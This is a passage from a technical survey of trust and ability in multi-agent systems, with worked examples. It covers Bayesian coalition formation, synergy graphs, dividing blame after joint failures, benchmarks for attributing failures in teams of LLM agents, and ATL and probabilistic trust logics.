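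The simplest remedy is to treat the group as a single trustee with its own evidence pair ⟨r, s⟩, much as Troquard lets a system record confirmations for groups as well as agents. A joint record reflects the effects of shared suppliers and clashes between members, even if nobody knows about them. But ten agents can form 1,023 groups and twenty can form more than a million, so most groups will never have worked together. A formal model of the members' joint strategies can cover untried groups if someone can describe the system. Without such a model, the trustor has to judge untried groups from the results of other groups.

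### Learning about partners from joint results

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2010), in *Sequentially optimal repeated coalition formation under uncertainty*, do this by giving each agent a hidden type that stands for its abilities. Every agent knows its own type and has a probability for each possible type of the others. The agents also know how likely each result is for any combination of types. They then repeat four steps:

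1. Each agent estimates the value of the groups it could join and the projects they could take on.
2. The agents negotiate who works with whom, on what, and for what share of the reward.
3. Each group carries out its project, and its members see the result. They do not see the results of other groups.
4. Each agent updates its beliefs about its partners by Bayes' rule.

In their example, a carpenter who knows that she is good wants an electrician for a building project. She thinks the first electrician is good with probability 0.5, medium with 0.3 and bad with 0.2. For the second electrician, her probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. An ambitious project pays 1,000 if it succeeds and a moderate one pays 500:

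| Electrician's type | Ambitious project succeeds | Moderate project succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Bad | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The carpenter attempts an ambitious project with the first electrician, and it fails. She multiplies each probability by the chance that an electrician of that type would have failed, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. After dividing by their sum, 0.46, she believes that the electrician is good with probability 0.22, medium with 0.39 and bad with 0.39. Her beliefs about the second electrician do not change, but her best choice does:

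| Expected payment to the pair | Before the failure | After the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, first electrician | 540 | 370 |
| Moderate, first electrician | 415 | 391 |
| Ambitious, second electrician | 430 | 430 |
| Moderate, second electrician | 400 | 400 |

An agent that always picks the highest expected payment may never find out how good the others are. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier therefore test a method called VPI (value of perfect information), which adds a bonus for what the agent could learn. Before the failure, there was a 0.3 chance that the second electrician was good. If he was, the ambitious project would have been worth 800, which is 260 more than the carpenter's best option at the time. The bonus is 0.3 × 260 = 78, which raises the second electrician's score from 430 to 508. The first electrician gets a bonus of 75, because discovering that he was bad would make the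 carpenter switch. With these bonuses, she would still have started with the first electrician.

They simulated agents that formed companies to bid for software projects. The agents knew each other's roles, such as programmer or interface designer, but not how good the others were. Some began with uniform beliefs and others with misinformed ones, which gave a probability of 0.7 to a wrong type. The table shows what the agents earned in the last 50 of 500 rounds, as a percentage of what agents that knew everybody's type earned:

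| Method | 5 agents, uniform | 5 agents, misinformed | 10 agents, uniform | 10 agents, misinformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI | 50.2 | 46.4 | 76.9 | 74.5 |
| Assume each partner's likeliest type | 91.7 | 40.7 | 70.4 | 55.2 |
| Highest immediate payment | 27.6 | 35.0 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| Look one round ahead | 28.8 | 27.0 | 40.3 | 43.0 |

VPI was the most dependable method, though with five agents and uniform beliefs a much cruder one beat it easily.

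The agents using VPI earned well without learning much about most of their partners. In one ten-agent setting, after 500 rounds, only 8 of their 90 beliefs about each other gave the true type a probability above one half. They had found groups that worked and had no reason to investigate further. An outsider who relied on these beliefs to judge individual agents would have been badly misled.

Agents that learn types instead of group records can apply what they learn to new tasks. In another simulation, five bandits committed petty crimes in pairs for 400 rounds before they could attempt a train robbery, which required three particular types to work together. The agents using VPI did best in both phases, and only their earnings jumped once the robbery became possible.

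The method depends on the table that turns types into chances of success, and it assumes that everyone knows this table. The repository's designer could include a type for "resells books from service 3", and the agents would then discover it after a few failed joint orders. If the designer has not thought of that possibility, the agents will attribute the failures to incompetence.

### Synergy graphs

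In *Modeling and Learning Synergy for Team Formation with Heterogeneous Agents*, Liemhetcharat and Veloso (2012) use the scores of small teams to learn how good each agent is and how well agents work together, without using such a table.

Their model is a synergy graph, a network in which each agent is a point and a short path between two agents means that they are compatible. Each agent also has a capability, given as a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean and a variance. The score of a pair is

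w(d) × (capability of the first + capability of the second)

where d is the number of links on the shortest path between them, and w is a weight that falls with distance, such as 1/d. A larger team's score is the average over all its pairs.

For example, agents A and B each have a mean capability of 5 and are neighbours, so the pair scores 10. Agent C has a capability of 23 but is four links away from both, so the pairs A–C and B–C each score 28/4 = 7, and adding C lowers the team's average from 10 to 8. Agent D has a capability of 20 but is a neighbour of both, so its pairs score 25 each, and adding D instead of C raises the average to 20.

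The variances combine in a similar way, so a trustor can estimate the probability that a team will reach a required score. With the variances in Liemhetcharat and Veloso's example, the score for the team of A, B and D has a standard deviation of about 1.5. If the task requires a score of at least 18, the team has about a 91% chance of reaching it.

The learning algorithm starts with a random graph:

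1. Given the graph, each observed team supplies an equation. If neighbours A and B average 10 together, for instance, their capabilities must add up to 10. The algorithm finds the capabilities that fit all the equations best.
2. It calculates how probable the observed scores are under this graph and these capabilities.
3. It adds or removes one link at random, keeping every agent connected, and repeats the first two steps.
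4. It keeps the change if the scores become more probable. It sometimes keeps a worse graph too, especially early on, so that it does not get stuck.

A second search of the same kind then looks for the best team by swapping one member at a time.

Liemhetcharat and Veloso first tested the algorithm on data from hidden synergy graphs. It received 100 scores for each pair and each trio, then tried to choose the best five agents out of six to ten. On a scale from 0 for the worst possible team to 100 for the best, its teams averaged 99.9. When the task had five separate parts, the average fell to 89.7 and the scores varied widely. These results show that the algorithm can recover a synergy graph where one exists, but not whether real teams fit such a graph. The algorithm also used a lot of data, since 100 scores for every pair and trio of ten agents come to 16,500 observations.

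A second test used simulated robots whose results did not come from a synergy graph. Each robot could perform some of three actions, each with a probability of success and a cost. Teams chosen using the learned graphs scored between 93 and 97, while those chosen by ASyMTRe, an established method, scored between 59 and 64, even though it had the true probabilities and costs. The comparison favors the graphs because ASyMTRe normally plans for a fixed number of outputs, and this test rewarded teams for producing as many as possible.

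A synergy graph cannot accurately represent the repository. While service 3 was trading, service 1 worked equally well with services 2 and 3, so it should be a neighbour of both. Services 2 and 3 are then at most two links apart, and with w = 1/d their pair gets at least half the weight of a pair of neighbours, although their actual ability to deliver two copies is zero. Liemhetcharat and Veloso chose this property, reasoning that two agents who both work well with a third should work well with each other, but people in the same line of business are an exception.

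Assessing agents in pairs can also miss a problem that appears only in larger groups. If three resellers share a stock of two books, any two of them can each deliver a copy, but all three cannot.

### Whose record should change after a failure?

When a group fails, a trustor can divide the blame among its members according to how likely each is to have failed. Counting a full failure against every member is unfair to those who did their part.

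Suppose a job needs both A and B. A's record is ⟨17, 1⟩ and B's is ⟨6, 2⟩, so the beta model gives estimated success rates of 0.9 and 0.7. If their failures are independent, the pair succeeds with probability 0.63 and fails with probability 0.37. Now suppose the trustor sees only that the pair failed. Using the same calculation as for the causes of service 2's failure, the probability that A failed is 0.10/0.37 = 0.27, and the probability that B failed is 0.30/0.37 = 0.81.

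A's record should therefore become ⟨17, 2⟩ with probability 0.27 and ⟨18, 1⟩ with probability 0.73. Averaging the estimates from these two records gives A's new estimate, and the same method works for B:

| | Before | Blame divided by probability | Full failure for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.892 | 0.857 |
| B | 0.700 | 0.654 | 0.636 |

The trustor can get the same estimates by adding 0.73 successes and 0.27 failures to A's record, and 0.19 successes and 0.81 failures to B's. This is convenient, but it makes the records look slightly more certain than they are. It also doesn't record that both updates came from the same failed task. The trustor needs that information if it later learns that A did its part, because it should then attribute the whole failure to B.

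Dividing blame in this way favours agents that already have a good reputation. If A works with a newcomer whose estimate is 0.5 and the pair fails, the newcomer is at fault with probability 0.91. This inference is right given the evidence, but an established agent that has become less reliable could avoid much of the blame for some time if it kept working with new partners.

A trustor can estimate each agent's success rate by observing the agents in different pairs. If A and B always work together, it can learn that the pair succeeds 63% of the time, but not each agent's own rate. Suppose that A and C together succeed 72% of the time, and B and C 56%. If a pair's success rate is the product of its members' rates, then A's rate squared is 0.63 × 0.72/0.56 = 0.81, which gives 0.9 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.8 for C. This assumes that no two agents work especially well or badly together. Three pairs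 provide only enough information to estimate three unknowns, so detecting compatibility would require larger groups or further assumptions.

### Finding the culprit in teams of LLM agents

LLM agents usually leave a written log of what each one said and did, so a trustor can, in principle, read the log to find out which agent made a mistake.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can do this reading. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They call an error decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several such errors, the earliest one counts. (By this definition, the failed order for two copies of *Robinson Crusoe* has no culprit, since neither service 1 nor service 2 could have supplied the second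 copy.)

Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own first judgements. GPT-4o then tried to name the responsible agent and the decisive step in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it noticed a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when GPT-4o did not know the right answer to the original task:

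| Method | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, hand-built team | Step, hand-built team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Repeated halving | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |

Reading the whole log at once identified the agent about half the time, well above chance. For the generated teams, every method found the step less often than a random guess would. In the longest logs, which ran to 130 steps, step accuracy fell to nearly zero.

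Results from 2026 are better but still poor for individual cases. *DeFA* (2026) reports that three language models reading the Who&When logs step by step named the right agent in 41% to 47% of cases and the exact step in 22% to 27%. They came within three steps of the error about 60% of the time, which would help someone already planning to check the log. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that steps were much harder to identify than agents for every method it compared.

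One reason is that an agent can repeat a mistake that another agent made. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) describe a team looking for the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. Their method first estimates which earlier steps each step relied on. It then checks whether the receiving agent in each of these handoffs introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one, and gives the findings to a model that judges the whole log.

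On 1,228 failed runs, BLADE identified the step that caused the failure 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than the same model reading the whole log at once. Using only the dependencies between steps gave mixed results, but checking the handoffs added 2.4 to 3.4 points on all four sets of runs where Guo and colleagues measured its effect separately. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) uses a statistical method adapted from software debugging. The method runs the task repeatedly and looks for actions that are more common in failures than in successes.

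Newer datasets contain many more failed runs because researchers create failures deliberately. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs. Each was made by inserting an error into a successful run, and the altered run was kept only if it failed. Researchers therefore know what caused each failure without expert labelling, but inserting an error can also leave traces unrelated to the error.

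*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tests for traces that reveal where an error was inserted. On one part of Who&When Pro, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of runs. A simple word-counting program that looked at each step on its own found it in every run. A rule that read no words found it in 310 of 311 runs, because the agent's written reasoning stopped just after the inserted error. Models trained on these labels scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps.

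Another dataset, AFTraj, mixes inserted errors with natural ones. The percentages of faulty steps found show how much the difference matters:

| | Inserted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Word-counting program | 65.7 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9 | 54.5 |

The right-hand column is relevant here because a trustor deals with natural failures. Part of the gap may come from the type of task, since all the coding failures in this set were inserted and most of the natural failures came from other work.

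Several agents are often at fault. On 600 conversations from a third dataset, Aegis, GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of cases, or 23.0% after Xu and Gao corrected for differences in how names were written. Even after this correction, about a quarter of the agents it named were not at fault. On a measure that gives partial credit, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% without the correction, while a rule that blames every agent scored 49.2%.

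People do better than automated judges on some kinds of task. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators each looked for the critical error in each of 486 failed runs. Their agreement was 0.91 for one set of tasks and 0.67 for longer programming jobs, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that many failures have an identifiable cause that current automated judges miss, although annotators can agree and still be wrong.

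*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out a faulty test or environment before blaming an agent for a failure, for example by running the same agent in a different environment to see whether it still fails. It also keeps the final attribution of blame as a signed human decision, separate from an automated judge's proposal.

### What wrong verdicts do to individual records

Imagine a team of three that completes 80 jobs out of 100. A caused twelve of the failures, B six and C two. An automated judge names the right agent 55% of the time, slightly better than GPT-4o did on Who&When, and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. On average, the records will look like this:

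| | Failures caused | Failures recorded | Estimate from true record | Estimate from judge's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8.4 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| B | 6 | 6.5 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| C | 2 | 5.2 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The order is still right, but the gap between A and C has shrunk from ten percentage points to three. Nearly four fifths of the failures on C's record were caused by other agents. With fewer jobs, chance could easily reverse the order.

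This fits a more encouraging result from Zhang and colleagues, whose three methods all correctly identified which agent in the hand-built team caused the most failures, even though they were often wrong about individual cases. The result is weaker than it looks because a judge that always blamed the web-browsing agent would have passed the same test.

A trustor that knew the judge's error rates could correct for them. In the example, it would subtract 4.5 from each agent's recorded failures and divide by 0.325, which recovers 12, 6 and 2. But the division makes chance variation about three times as large, and a real judge's mistakes are unlikely to be random. The error rates must also come from failures like the trustor's own, and AFTraj shows how much these rates can differ between inserted and natural errors.

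It is therefore safer to record a verdict as a fraction of a failure than as a whole one, and to keep the group's own evidence pair alongside the individual records. Because the group's pair does not depend on a verdict, it gives the trustor an unbiased basis for deciding whether to use the same group again for the same kind of job, though it does not help in deciding whom to replace.

### Distrust between members

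A group of capable agents can also fail because its members will not work together. *Computational Models of Trust* (Erriquez, 2012) addresses this with a framework for forming groups in which no member distrusts another, given a list of who distrusts whom.

Suppose that among four agents, A, B, C and D, the only distrust is that B and D distrust C. The maximal distrust-free groups are then {A, B, D} and {A, C}, because adding another agent to either would introduce distrust. The groups would be the same if C also distrusted B and D, because one unwilling member is enough to break up a group.

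Erriquez also defines measures of how trustworthy an agent is to the whole society or to a particular group. A simple measure of this kind is the share of maximal groups that include the agent, which is 1 for A and 0.5 for each of the others. B, C and D get the same score even though two agents distrust C and nobody distrusts B or D. Counting the agents that distrust each one would separate C from B and D, but a few fake identities could manipulate that count more easily.

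Listing the maximal groups can become impractical. If thirty agents are divided into ten trios, and each agent distrusts only the other two members of its trio, a maximal group contains one agent from each trio, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 maximal groups.

Absence of distrust is a weak condition because even strangers meet it. Erriquez therefore also combines distrust with positive trust to form distrust-free groups. A trustor could accept the absence of distrust for a routine job but require positive trust when members must share money or confidential data.

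The framework takes distrust as given, whether or not it is justified. Erriquez applies it act by act to the plot of *Othello*, where the decisive distrust comes from Iago's lies about Desdemona. A seller in a market could likewise keep two rivals from working together by making one suspicious of the other.

A trustor can use distrust between members mainly to estimate whether a group will form and stay together. If a group has an 80% chance of staying together long enough to complete a job, and a 72.9% chance of completing it once it gets to work, multiplying the two gives an overall chance of 58%. This works only if the two figures don't count the same evidence. If B distrusts C because C has failed B before, those failures may already be in C's record, in which case excluding C as well would count them twice.

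Trust between agents also does not make up for a lack of ability. Services 2 and 3 cannot deliver two copies together, even if they trust each other completely.

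## Verifying ability from a model of the system

Services 2 and 3 have never filled a joint order, so a client could not learn from past orders that they cannot deliver two copies. A client with a correct description of the supply chain could still work this out before ordering.

Model checking automates this reasoning. A program takes a finite-state model of the system and a property written in a formal language, and checks whether the model has the property. For questions about ability, the usual language is alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman set out in 2002. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) describes an extended version, ATL*, as one of the most important agent logics of the last two decades.

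### Strategies that work whatever the others do

In ATL, a group is able to bring about a result if its members have a joint strategy that ensures the result whatever everyone else does. Akintunde and colleagues' delivery vehicle with a nearly flat battery makes a convenient example, with some invented numbers and a second agent, the operator of a charging point:

- The vehicle starts at the depot, three stages from the customer. Each stage takes one step and one unit of charge, and the battery holds three units.
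- In each step, the vehicle chooses to drive or wait, and the operator chooses to supply power or refuse.
- If the vehicle waits at the depot while the operator supplies power, it gains one unit. It cannot charge on the road.

The formula ⟨⟨vehicle⟩⟩F delivered means that the vehicle has a strategy that ensures eventual delivery. If the vehicle has two units of charge, this formula is false because the operator might refuse to supply the third unit it needs. The formula ⟨⟨vehicle, operator⟩⟩F delivered is true because together they can charge once and then drive. The operator cannot deliver the parcel by itself, but it can prevent delivery.

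In this definition, the members fix their strategies first, and the other agents can then respond with any strategy. *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (2019) states that the members must have strategies that work against all strategies of the other agents.

If every agent can see the whole state, a program can find the answer by working backwards:

1. Mark every state in which the parcel has arrived.
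2. Look for unmarked states from which the group has a joint action that leads to a marked state whatever the others choose, and mark those too.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no more states.

The group is able to deliver from exactly the marked states. The number of rounds it takes to mark a state is also the number of steps within which the group can guarantee delivery, so the same procedure handles deadlines. For a vehicle at the depot, the results are:

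| Charge | Vehicle alone | Vehicle and operator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | able, in 3 steps | able, in 3 steps |
| 2 | not able | able, in 4 steps |
| 1 | not able | able, in 5 steps |
| 0 | not able | able, in 6 steps |

With one unit of charge and a deadline of four steps, not even the pair can do the job.

ATL formulas can also describe how agents change each other's abilities, by nesting one strategic formula inside another (*Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, 2023). For example, with two units of charge, the vehicle and the operator can together reach a state in which the vehicle can deliver alone.

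This standard is strict. With two units of charge, the vehicle counts as unable even if the operator has never refused a request, because ATL cannot express that a refusal is unlikely. To rely on the operator, a trustor must include it in the group or add its habits to the model as a rule.

The other difficulty is the number of states. This model has only 16 (four positions times four levels of charge), but ten such vehicles have 16¹⁰ joint states, more than a trillion. Practical model checkers such as MCMAS, a tool for multi-agent systems, therefore represent large sets of states compactly instead of listing each state.

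### Having a strategy and knowing which one it is

Agents usually see only part of the state, and this creates a gap between having a strategy and being able to use it.

Suppose service 2 can buy a book from one of two wholesalers, North and South. Exactly one of them has a copy, service 2 cannot tell which, and there is time for only one order. Ordering from the wholesaler that has the book will work, so service 2 can know that it has a winning strategy. But it doesn't know which strategy wins, and if it guesses at random it will fail half the time. Logicians call knowing that some strategy works *de dicto* knowledge, and knowing of a particular strategy that it works *de re* knowledge.

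A strategy is uniform if it prescribes the same action in all states that the agent cannot tell apart. An agent can deliberately follow only a uniform strategy, because it cannot act on differences it does not observe. "Order from whoever has the book" is not uniform for service 2, which cannot tell who has the book. A trustor whose definition of ability allows such strategies will credit service 2 with an ability that it can exercise only by luck.

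An agent's ability can also depend on its memory. If there were time for two orders, service 2 could try North and then South, provided it remembered that North had turned it down. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* covers agents that remember everything they have observed and those that act only on their current local state. For the second kind, Akintunde and colleagues report that a program can always determine whether the agents have the ability in question, though the worst cases are at least as hard as NP-complete problems such as scheduling.

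### Actual trust

Akintunde and colleagues build their notion of actual trust on ATL. In their model, every agent has a set of private local states, a set of actions, and a rule for which actions are available in each local state. The environment counts as an extra agent. A global state combines all the local states, and an agent cannot distinguish two global states if its local state is the same in both. Each agent also has a fixed, publicly declared set of goals it intends to bring about, and these must not contradict each other.

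Agent i then trusts group Γ to bring about φ, written T(i, Γ, φ), if two conditions hold in every state that i cannot rule out:

- Γ has a joint action after which φ holds in the next state, whatever the other agents do.
- φ fits the intentions of all the members of Γ.

Suppose the vehicle is one stage from the customer, has some charge left and intends to deliver, so it can deliver in the next step. A customer that can read the battery level trusts the vehicle. A customer that cannot read it does not, because the battery might be empty. Both are right by this definition. Actual trust can therefore be absent because the trustee is unable or only because the trustor knows too little. The second customer needs a battery reading rather than another vehicle.

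The published definition is narrower than the idea behind it in several ways. It covers only results the group can achieve in the next step. A fully charged vehicle at the depot fails the test because no strategy gets it to the customer in one step. Replacing "in the next state" with "at some point" would correct this. Akintunde and colleagues name multi-step strategies as an extension.

The formula also omits the trustee's knowledge. Akintunde and colleagues' informal description requires the group to have the knowledge needed for the task, but their formal condition requires only that a suitable action exist in each state the trustor considers possible. A client that knows about North and South would therefore trust service 2 to obtain the book, even though service 2 has to guess. They say they use the *de dicto* reading and leave the stronger one outside the scope of their work, but the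 stronger reading is what matters to a trustor about to place an order.

The condition on intentions can be read in two ways. The formula intersects φ with the goals that all the members share, which suggests that φ must be one of those goals. According to the accompanying text, φ need only be consistent with each member's intentions. If the charging operator intends to keep its equipment running and has no view about parcels, it meets this weaker condition but not the stronger one. The weaker condition therefore admits a member with no reason to help, but requiring φ to be a shared goal excludes anyone who would help for a fee without adopting the customer's goal.

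On either reading, the trustor takes declared intentions at face value, so a seller that falsely declares an intention to deliver will pass. Systems that rely on agents' descriptions of themselves have the same weakness.

### The bit-transmission case

Akintunde and colleagues illustrate the definition with a standard problem from the theory of distributed systems. A sender wants to communicate one bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver over a faulty channel. The receiver should then send back an acknowledgement. The task, which they call recack, is complete when the receiver has the bit and the sender has the acknowledgement. If the bit is 0, there are three possible states:

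| State | Sender's local state | Receiver's local state | Task complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet received | 0 | nothing | no |
| Received | 0 | 0 | no |
| Acknowledged | 0, acknowledged | 0 | yes |

Three more states cover the case in which the bit is 1. All the agents intend the acknowledgement to arrive, so the condition on intentions is met. Does the sender trust the receiver to complete the task?

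Akintunde and colleagues conclude that the sender trusts the receiver from the initial state, but under their own definition it does so only after the acknowledgement arrives. They argue that, from the initial state, the sender need only consider the state in which the receiver has the bit and can send the acknowledgement. However, the sender's local state is the same before and after the bit arrives, so it cannot rule out either state. Before the bit arrives, the receiver has nothing to acknowledge, and no action of its own can complete the task in the next step. The sender therefore does not trust the receiver in either state. Trust holds once the acknowledgement arrives because the sender can then tell that the task is complete.

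The mistake is easy to fix if the channel is reliable. The fix is to allow strategies of several steps and have the sender assess the sender and receiver as a group. The group has a strategy in which the sender sends the bit and the receiver acknowledges it.

An unreliable channel is harder to deal with. If the model lets the environment drop messages, a strategy must succeed even if the environment drops every message, and no strategy can. Sending the message a hundred times doesn't change the verdict, even if each copy has a 90% chance of getting through. Many tasks have the same problem, and for them a trustor needs probabilities instead of guarantees.

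### Why trust in a group does not extend to a larger one

In ATL, adding members to a group never removes an ability. If the vehicle can deliver no matter what the operator does, the vehicle and the operator can also deliver as a group, because the operator can take any action.

Actual trust in a group doesn't always extend to a larger group that contains it, as Akintunde and colleagues prove with a three-agent example. Agents 1 and 2 both intend φ, and agent 3 intends the opposite. Even if agent 1 trusts the group {1, 2} to bring about φ, it cannot trust {1, 2, 3} to do so, because the three have no shared intention that includes φ.

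In the proof, agent 1 trusts {1, 2}, so these two agents can bring about φ even if agent 3 does everything it can to stop them. They can still do so after agent 3 nominally joins the group, but the trustor can no longer expect all three to act as a team. A trustor that finds a large group untrustworthy should therefore check its subgroups before giving up on the task.

### Adding probability, goals and intentions

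Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, develop a logic called PRTL* that handles uncertainty about both events and motives. They follow Castelfranchi and Falcone in separating ability from willingness, and give each its own operator.

The underlying model is a stochastic game. In each step, all the agents choose actions at the same time, and the next state follows a known probability distribution that depends on those actions. Each agent also has a mental state, made up of goals and an intention. Its goals are general attitudes, such as a taste for risk, and rarely change. Its intention is the plan it is currently committed to, which determines how it acts. Other agents can see its actions but usually not its goals or intention.

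The model also distinguishes between the intentions an agent could adopt (its legal intentions) and those it is prepared to adopt, given its goals and beliefs (its possible intentions). For example, returning a wallet is a legal intention for a thief, but it may not be a possible one.

Let A be the trustor, B the trustee and ψ the task. A has a probability for each history, meaning each course that events may have taken so far, including the parts A could not observe. In the simpler version of the logic, where mental states settle how agents act, A's trust in B is

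competence trust = Σ (A's belief in the history) × (highest probability of ψ under any legal intention of B)

disposition trust = Σ (A's belief in the history) × (lowest probability of ψ under any possible intention of B)

where both sums run over the histories that A cannot tell apart. These formulas apply when A wants to know whether its trust is at least some value q. For upper limits, the highest and lowest probabilities change places.

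### Alice and Bob

The paper's running example is an investment game. Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice withholds her money, both keep what they have. If she invests it with Bob, he turns their combined $15 into $40 and can share it equally or keep it all.

Bob is either an investor, who wants a long-term relationship, or an opportunist. Alice cannot tell which he is, so she gives each a probability of 0.5. An opportunist keeps the money, while an investor shares it if he thinks the probability that Alice is an active partner, rather than a passive one, is above 0.7.

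To find out what an investor would do, we need Bob's belief about Alice. He starts by thinking that she is active with probability 2/3. An active Alice invests with probability 0.9 and a passive one with probability 0.3. Once she has invested, Bayes' rule gives

(2/3 × 0.9) / (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3) = 0.6/0.7 = 0.86

This is above 0.7, so an investor will share. Alice doesn't know Bob's rule, however. Her own guess is that an investor shares with probability 0.75. Huang and colleagues calculate three different values for Alice:

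| Bob's goal | Alice's belief | Could he share? | Will he share? | Alice's guess that he will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Opportunist | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 1 (competence trust) | 0.5 (disposition trust) | 0.375 (belief) |

Alice is certain that Bob can share the money but much less certain that he will. If she invests, she gets $20 when Bob shares and nothing when he doesn't, so her expected return is $20 based on competence trust, $10 based on disposition trust and $7.50 based on belief. If she withholds the money, she has $10. She should therefore invest if she goes by competence trust and withhold if she goes by belief. If she goes by disposition trust, she has no reason to prefer either choice.

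Alice could calculate the first and third figures herself, but not the second, because disposition trust uses Bob's actual rule, which she cannot observe. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe an alternative that weights Bob's intentions by Alice's own estimates, which would give 0.375 here. They keep the original definition because the alternative leads to complicated estimates about other agents' estimates.

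Disposition trust can also fall sharply over a small doubt, because it depends on the worst of the trustee's possible intentions. Suppose an investor shares the money 99% of the time and keeps it 1% of the time. Because keeping it is one of his possible intentions, the lowest probability of sharing is 0, and Alice's disposition trust falls from 0.5 to 0. Huang and colleagues advise modellers to give each agent only one or a few possible intentions in any situation. This makes the trust values more informative but leaves out the small chances of betrayal that a cautious trustor may care about most.

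Unlike a simple product of ability and willingness, the logic can represent how trust itself influences behaviour. Bob's rule depends on what he believes about Alice, and the logic can also express more elaborate beliefs, such as "Bob believes with probability at least 0.7 that Alice's trust in him is at least 0.5". If Bob needed a probability above 0.9 that Alice was active, her investment would no longer persuade him, and her disposition trust would be 0 even though his goals had not changed.

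### When the trustor can see everything

The formulas become much simpler if the trustor has sure beliefs, which means that it always knows exactly what has happened, including what is in the other agents' minds. Huang and colleagues prove three equivalences for this case:

- A believes ψ with probability at least q exactly when the probability of ψ is at least q.
- A has competence trust of at least q in B exactly when B has a legal intention under which the probability of ψ is at least q.
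- A has disposition trust of at least q in B exactly when the probability of ψ is at least q under every possible intention of B.

They also show that having sure beliefs is equivalent to being able to observe the full state. If Alice could see Bob's goal, her disposition trust would be 1 for an investor and 0 for an opportunist, and her competence trust would be 1 for both. Two trustors who can both observe the full state must agree about a trustee, so if two trustors disagree, at least one of them lacks information.

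### What a program can decide

Checking PRTL* formulas is undecidable in general, so no program can give the right answer for every model and formula. This is because a trustor's beliefs depend on everything it has observed, and over an unlimited future they can take infinitely many values. Huang and colleagues prove undecidability for two problems: working out which goals and intentions agents will adopt from rules like Bob's, and checking a formula without such rules. Both remain undecidable even if the formulas concern only one agent's beliefs.

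They then identify three restricted versions that a program can handle:

| What the trustor can ask | Main restrictions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Will the task succeed within a fixed number of steps? | A fixed limit on trust about trust | At most exponential time, and PSPACE-hard |
| What happens in the long run? | One trustor, no trust about trust, no rules for adopting intentions, stable beliefs | PSPACE-complete |
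| Once the task is done for good, how likely is the trustor to become certain of it? | Only certainty counts, and only formulas of this form | Polynomial time |

A PSPACE problem can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, but solving it may take exponential time. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems within PSPACE. Only the problem in the last row is tractable in the usual sense, and it is a rather specialized one.

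The first row is the most useful for delegation because tasks usually have deadlines. Huang and colleagues consider it the best candidate for a working tool and think the restrictions on the other two are too strong for most practical purposes. Their paper is theoretical and includes no implementation.

A tool would still need the probabilities that Alice assigns to Bob's goals. Huang and colleagues suggest that these could come from experience, social norms or personal preferences, with equal probabilities when the trustor has no information. In practice, the trustor would often have to estimate them from past outcomes, and so would still need to keep records even with a probabilistic model.

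### When the trustor is a group

A separate line of work applies model checking to trust held by groups. *Formal verification of group and propagated trust in multi-agent systems* (Drawel, Bentahar and colleagues, 2022) presents a logic called BT in which several trustors judge one trustee.

In their model, every agent carries a list with one value for each other agent. To decide whether agent i trusts agent j to bring about φ, the checker finds all the reachable states in which i's value for j is the same as it is now. Agent i trusts j if φ holds in every one of those states, leaving aside the current one. Three further kinds of trust build on this:

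- Everyone in a group trusts j if each member does.
- A group has distributed trust in j if φ holds in all the states that every member's test picks out. One member may trust j to bring about φ, and another may trust j to ensure that φ leads to ψ. Neither trusts j to bring about ψ, but together they do.
- Trust propagates along a chain when one agent trusts another's trust in a third.

Their example of a chain is a patient who trusts her physician's trust in a radiologist about recommending a biopsy. By a rule of BT that has no exceptions, the patient then has propagated trust in the radiologist. Falcone and Castelfranchi, however, warn that a colleague's good opinion may hold only for the colleague. For example, a radiologist might give the physician's private patients more attention than anyone else's.

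In an earlier logic by the group behind BT, an agent could trust j to bring about φ only if φ was not yet true, on the reasoning that nobody needs to trust an agent to do what is already done. Anyone who trusted j to bring about φ therefore also trusted j to end that trust, which made statements about trust in trust useless. BT drops the requirement, but as a result every agent trusts every other agent to bring about logical truths.

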